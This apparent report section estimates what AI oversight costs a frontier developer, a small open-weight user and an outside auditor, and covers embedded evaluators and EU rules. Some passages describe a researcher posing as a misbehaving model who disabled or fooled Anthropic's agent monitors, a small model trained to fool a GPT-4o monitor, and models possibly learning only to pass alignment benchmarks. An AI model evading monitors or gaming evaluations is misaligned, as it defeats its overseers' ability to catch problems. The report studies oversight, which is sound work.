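Each additional user of a published dictionary adds almost no cost. If $u$ teams would otherwise have built the same tool, each team's share of the build cost falls from $B$ to $B/u$. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of activations for Gemma Scope 2, but a finished dictionary with 65,536 latents for the 1-billion-parameter model is about 0.6 gigabytes. McDougall and colleagues released the suite under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and a researcher can load a dictionary with a few lines of code. People can also browse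 the features in Neuronpedia, an online viewer, without running anything.

This has already spread the cost across at least five of the studies in this section, which used dictionaries from one of Google DeepMind's two suites. One, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), tracks how four kinds of fine-tuning change a small Gemma model. The researchers used the public SAEs unchanged and spent their own computing time on the fine-tuning and analysis.

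Sharing also gives every team the same gaps, so if a public dictionary lacks a latent for a dangerous concept, every team that relies on it will miss that concept. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* cites evidence that SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries from different random starts, but only for one combination of settings in each group.

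Most of this saving is unavailable to outsiders auditing closed models. Using a dictionary requires reading the model's activations, which customers who access a model over the internet normally can't do. Even if OpenAI published its SAE for GPT-4o, outsiders couldn't run it on GPT-4o. Stitching a dictionary from an open model has the same problem, because fitting the maps also requires the closed model's activations.

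The developer can still spread the cost over its own model versions and customers, as OpenAI did with its base-model SAE. But every company with closed models has to pay for its own first build. If five companies each spend $B$ on dictionaries for their own models, the total is $5B$, and an outside auditor still cannot use any of those dictionaries unless a company grants access to its model's activations.

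## Who could be priced out of oversight

An audit that is a very small expense for a frontier developer can cost a small company almost as much as running its model. The annual budgets below show where the difference comes from for a frontier developer, a company that serves its customers with an open-weight model (whose parameters anyone can download), and an outside auditor. They use costs from earlier sections, and any sum without a named source was calculated for this report.

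### Three annual budgets

The budgets assume that a GPU-hour costs $2, an hour of staff time costs $100 and an average conversation has 20,000 tokens. They also assume that each GPU performs about 100 trillion useful operations a second on live traffic, close to the rate in Goodfire's capture run, so 10¹⁸ FLOP cost about $5.60. Finally, they assume that training uses GPUs four times as efficiently, and that auditing agents and the models that read sampled transcripts cost the same as Claude Opus 4.7.

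The frontier developer serves a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and handles 100 trillion tokens every three weeks, which costs about $940 million a year. It watches for 20 kinds of harm in 100 domains and releases four versions a year. It spends 5% of the model's training compute ($0.7 million) on building dictionaries and builds 20 monitors at $192,000 each. Experts label 256 local examples for each monitor in each domain, and a language model reads enough transcripts from every version to rule out one-in-a-thousand problems in all 100 domains. Live monitoring adds 1% to the cost of serving, as in Anthropic's latest cascade. A hundred reviewers read flagged cases every day, and auditing agents run 170 scenarios of 235 turns ten times a week.

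The company runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one rented machine with eight GPUs, for $140,000 a year. The model handles 10 billion tokens a month across three domains, and the company tests two versions of it a year in each domain. Experts spend 186 hours writing a policy and labelling examples for one monitor, with no attack testing, and an engineer spends 500 hours a year keeping everything running. A small hosted model reads all the traffic at $0.10 per million tokens and flags 0.05% of conversations, which someone reviews. Every quarter, an auditing agent runs 170 scenarios ten times each, with 30 turns per run. The audited model runs on the rented machine, so the company pays extra only for the auditor and judge.

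The outside auditor examines four developers a year. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has set a precedent for this. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The budget assumes six staff for each developer and five engineers who build shared tools, at $300,000 a year per person. Every quarter, auditing agents run the long scenarios ten times on each developer's model. Once a year, the auditor samples transcripts from 100 domains at each developer.

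| Cost term | Frontier developer | Company with open-weight model | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and upkeep | $4.5 million | $69,000 | $1.5 million |
| Adapting and testing by domain and version | $2.0 million | $5,000 | $0.3 million |
| Routine monitoring | $9.4 million | $12,000 | None |
| Investigations by people | $29.2 million | $25,000 | $7.2 million |
| Investigations by agents | $5.0 million | $10,000 | $1.5 million |
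| Total | $50 million | $120,000 | $10.5 million |

The auditor's total is realistic. METR wrote in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that each of its three main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether.

Labor is the biggest expense in all three budgets. The frontier developer spends 58% of its budget on reviewing flagged cases. The company spends 57% on building and upkeep, all of it staff time, and salaries make up 83% of the auditor's costs.

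The frontier developer's audit costs about 5% as much as running the model, or 3 cents per million tokens served, while the company's costs 86% as much, or $1 per million tokens.

The frontier developer's 1% for routine monitoring is the least certain figure. Anthropic achieved that figure for weapons alone, and the budget assumes that one cascade can cover all 20 kinds of harm at the same price. If each needed its own cascade, monitoring would cost about $190 million and become the largest item by far.

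### What happens when something grows tenfold

Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest of the budget's assumptions alone.

| Tenfold increase in | Frontier developer | Company with open-weight model | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | $78–163 million | $120,000–228,000 | $17 million |
| Traffic | $398 million | $453,000 | $10.5 million |
| Number of domains | $69 million | $179,000 | $14 million |

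A larger model adds far less to the developer's and the company's audit costs than more traffic does. The lower figures assume the old monitor is still good enough for the new model, and the higher figures assume the monitor has to grow in proportion to the model. Even at the higher figure, the frontier developer's audit falls from 5% of the cost of serving to under 2%, because serving costs ten times as much. The auditor's costs rise because its agents have to query a more expensive model.

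More traffic raises costs much more for the two organisations that monitor it. If traffic grows tenfold and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the frontier developer needs a thousand reviewers a day instead of a hundred. The company's machine is so lightly used that it could handle the extra traffic if requests arrived evenly, so the cost of running the model would hardly change, but the audit would cost more than three times as much as the model. The company would probably raise the monitor's threshold or stop reviewing most of the flags. The auditor's costs don't change, because its samples stay the same size.

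Covering more domains raises all three bills moderately, as long as the auditors look for the same harms in each domain. If the frontier developer instead had to watch for 200 kinds of harm, and each new monitor produced its own false alarms, its total bill would be about $360 million. Nearly all of the increase would pay for staff time.

### The argument that cost limits oversight

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic held back monitoring with its first classifiers partly because of the cost. In the frontier budget, the classifiers' original 23.7% overhead would come to about $220 million a year, more than four times the cost of the rest of the audit, and they covered only one subject. Having a model of equal size read everything would cost about $940 million. The classifiers' high refusal rate was also an obstacle, and a bigger computing budget would not have fixed it.

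Srikumar and Nguyen argue more broadly that businesses using AI agents currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, not on risk. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. The stakes are rising because the share of agents' tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Even Google expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its internal agents. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that Anthropic's cheaper cascade took engineering work that most businesses haven't done.

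They give no figures on how businesses choose what to monitor, so this is an informed opinion, but the second budget makes it plausible. More than half of the company's bill is for building and upkeep, which cost the same regardless of traffic. With a tenth of the traffic, the company would still pay about $88,000, nearly three-quarters of the full bill.

Competition could make this worse. By skipping the audit, a rival of the company in the second budget could cut the cost of running and auditing the model by 46%, while a rival of the frontier developer would save only about 5%. How much this matters depends on the business's other costs. A bank that uses agents to check new clients could probably absorb $120,000, which is roughly one employee's pay, but the same expense might put a start-up out of business if its main product is cheap access to an open model.

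### The argument that audits stay affordable

The most basic counterargument is that probes and fixed-size classifiers use a smaller share of computation as models grow. The frontier budget supports this, whether or not it includes a bigger monitor.

The benefit depends on how weak a monitor can be and still work, which METR's early measurements don't settle. METR's 2025 progress report says that models able to complete longer tasks are better monitors, but also better at evading monitors. METR trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, and the small model learned to fool it, even though GPT-4o is about 25 times larger by Epoch AI's estimate of around 200 billion parameters. METR hopes eventually to measure how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be. Until someone does, the twofold gap between $78 million and $163 million is a fair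 measure of the uncertainty.

Open tools are the other reason for optimism. Companies can download dictionaries, classifiers and auditing agents that someone else paid to build. METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

But free tools would save the company in the second budget at most a quarter of its bill. A ready-made policy and classifier would save the 186 hours of expert time, or 15% of the bill, and running a probe on the company's own machine instead of paying for a hosted monitor would save another 10% at most. The company would still need an engineer to install the tools, test them on its own data and fix them after each update, and someone to read the flags.

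Frontier developers can therefore probably afford oversight, unless they insist on having a very large model read everything. Small companies that run their own models are at greater risk, mostly because they are short of staff time. They could instead buy access to a model from a large developer that already monitors its traffic, which would spread the fixed costs over many customers, but they would then depend on monitoring they can't inspect.

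### Who pays the outside evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outsiders evaluate their models from inside the company. The arrangements differ in who pays, but the developer usually supplies the computing power.

In October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gives the team's six researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Donors pay for METR's work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use many free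 tokens from the companies.

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that averages at least $400 million a year, about 27 times what METR hoped to raise for its three programmes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says that pooled or government money, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

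Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company it evaluates. A firm with both ties seems unlikely to meet those criteria, even if its staff do careful work.

OpenAI's pilot, announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves four organisations that test AI models: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. They take no payment from the company, which covers computing, devices and a workspace. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. At the salaries in the third budget, that is about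 $600,000 of staff time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to supply Apollo with the tools and compute for its tests.

Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It still comes closer than any other arrangement to giving outsiders the activations they need for probes and dictionaries.

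Supplying an auditor's computing costs a developer relatively little. In the third budget, the agents and samples for one developer cost about $460,000 a year, or 0.05% of what the frontier developer spends on serving its model. Even so, accepting the computing makes the auditor dependent on the developer. Transluce, for example, can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

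### What money for compute can't buy

Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't examine a closed model's activations without permission. The OpenAI pilot gives Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and lets Transluce's staff read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. However, OpenAI's general terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow assessors to see model checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation needs them.

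When auditors get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models shortly before release could not have caught several recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally. Spending more on testing the final version would not help with either problem.

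Even deep access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR could publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. All three evaluators can still say publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions.

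Skilled auditors are scarce. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so putting a team of six inside each of four developers would take nearly all of them. The work is also hard to automate. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the company's monitoring of its own agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Monitoring more tokens would not have exposed the weaknesses the researcher found.

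There is also no settled method to spend the money on. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent.

Cotra adds that companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An auditor could measure the scores more precisely by repeating the tests many times, but that wouldn't resolve this uncertainty.

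Users' time is another limit, since extra hardware can shorten the delay a text classifier adds but can't remove it.

Privacy rules prevent auditors from reviewing some conversations, whatever their budget. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. An automated monitor may still be able to check those conversations as they happen, but nobody can sample them afterwards. If a problem occurs mainly among those customers, finding no sign of it in a sample of other customers' conversations doesn't rule it out. Anthropic can also require METR to redact customer data and legally privileged material.

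### How much compute goes to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and pledged it 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

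The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If OpenAI's capacity had grown at that rate after the pledge, the pledged compute would have been about 1% of its total three years later.

A fifth of a current compute budget would be far more than the audits in this section cost. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, and 20% of that would pay for the $50 million frontier budget about 27 times over. But the pledge was for research, which can use far more compute than routine audits.

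*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and that a third party check the figures. The main aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the figures would also show how much compute developers use for oversight. In the paper's invented example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 21% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. The classifiers would therefore use 19% as much compute as serving customers, which is much closer to the figure for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers than to the figure for its latest.

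Such a disclosure would be an imperfect guide to safety work. Dean and Larsen count any research that also improves capabilities as capabilities research, so some safety projects would be counted in the largest category. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, it is more than the 4% for classifiers.

### What European law requires

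The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Their providers have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and test them, including against deliberate attacks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

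Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the threshold can depend on which rounds of training are counted. By the 6ND rule, its main training run took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and the later rounds could easily push the total over.

The Act doesn't set a minimum share of compute for any of this, or require probes or dictionaries. But developers who sign the safety chapter of a voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to give evaluators adequate time, access and compute, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators.

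Most of these duties don't apply to the company in the second budget. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The company could have other duties if it used the model for something the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan. Srikumar and Nguyen note that people must be able to oversee such systems effectively, and doubt that most businesses have the means to.

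Official cost estimates are old and narrow. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The estimate predates the rules for general-purpose models and is far below the $120,000 in the second budget, which includes a full year of monitoring. For a frontier developer, the possible fines are larger than the likely bill. A 3% fine on turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, six times the entire frontier budget.

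### Ways of paying

When a developer pays its evaluator directly, the money is easy to find, but the evaluator has a reason to keep the developer happy. An evaluator funded by donations avoids this conflict but has to keep raising money, and donors can lose interest.

If developers had to pay a fee into a common fund, they would still pay for audits but would no longer choose the evaluator. The four developers in the third budget would each owe about $2.6 million a year, or 0.28% of what the frontier developer spends on serving its model. Smaller firms would owe far less under a proportional fee than a flat one. A flat $2.6 million would be 19 times what the company in the second budget spends on running its model, while a fee of 0.28% of that spending would be about $390.

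Public compute would let auditors work without relying on developers' tokens, but it would cover at most 17% of the costs in the third budget and can't provide the weights of a closed model. It would probably do more good in universities that study open models, where chips and storage are often the main obstacle. The dictionaries and probes they produce could be free for everyone.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring according to risk, which reduces the cost instead of moving it to someone else. They recommend following cybersecurity practice, where companies may log only one in every thousand packets of network traffic and concentrate on the most sensitive systems. If the frontier developer had people review flags from only the riskiest tenth of its traffic, and flags were spread evenly, the largest item in its budget would fall from $29 million to $3 million. The company in the second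 budget would save less, because the engineer's 500 hours don't depend on how much traffic the company monitors. Companies can start without a new law or fund, but someone has to judge the risks correctly, and a business short of money has a reason to underestimate them.
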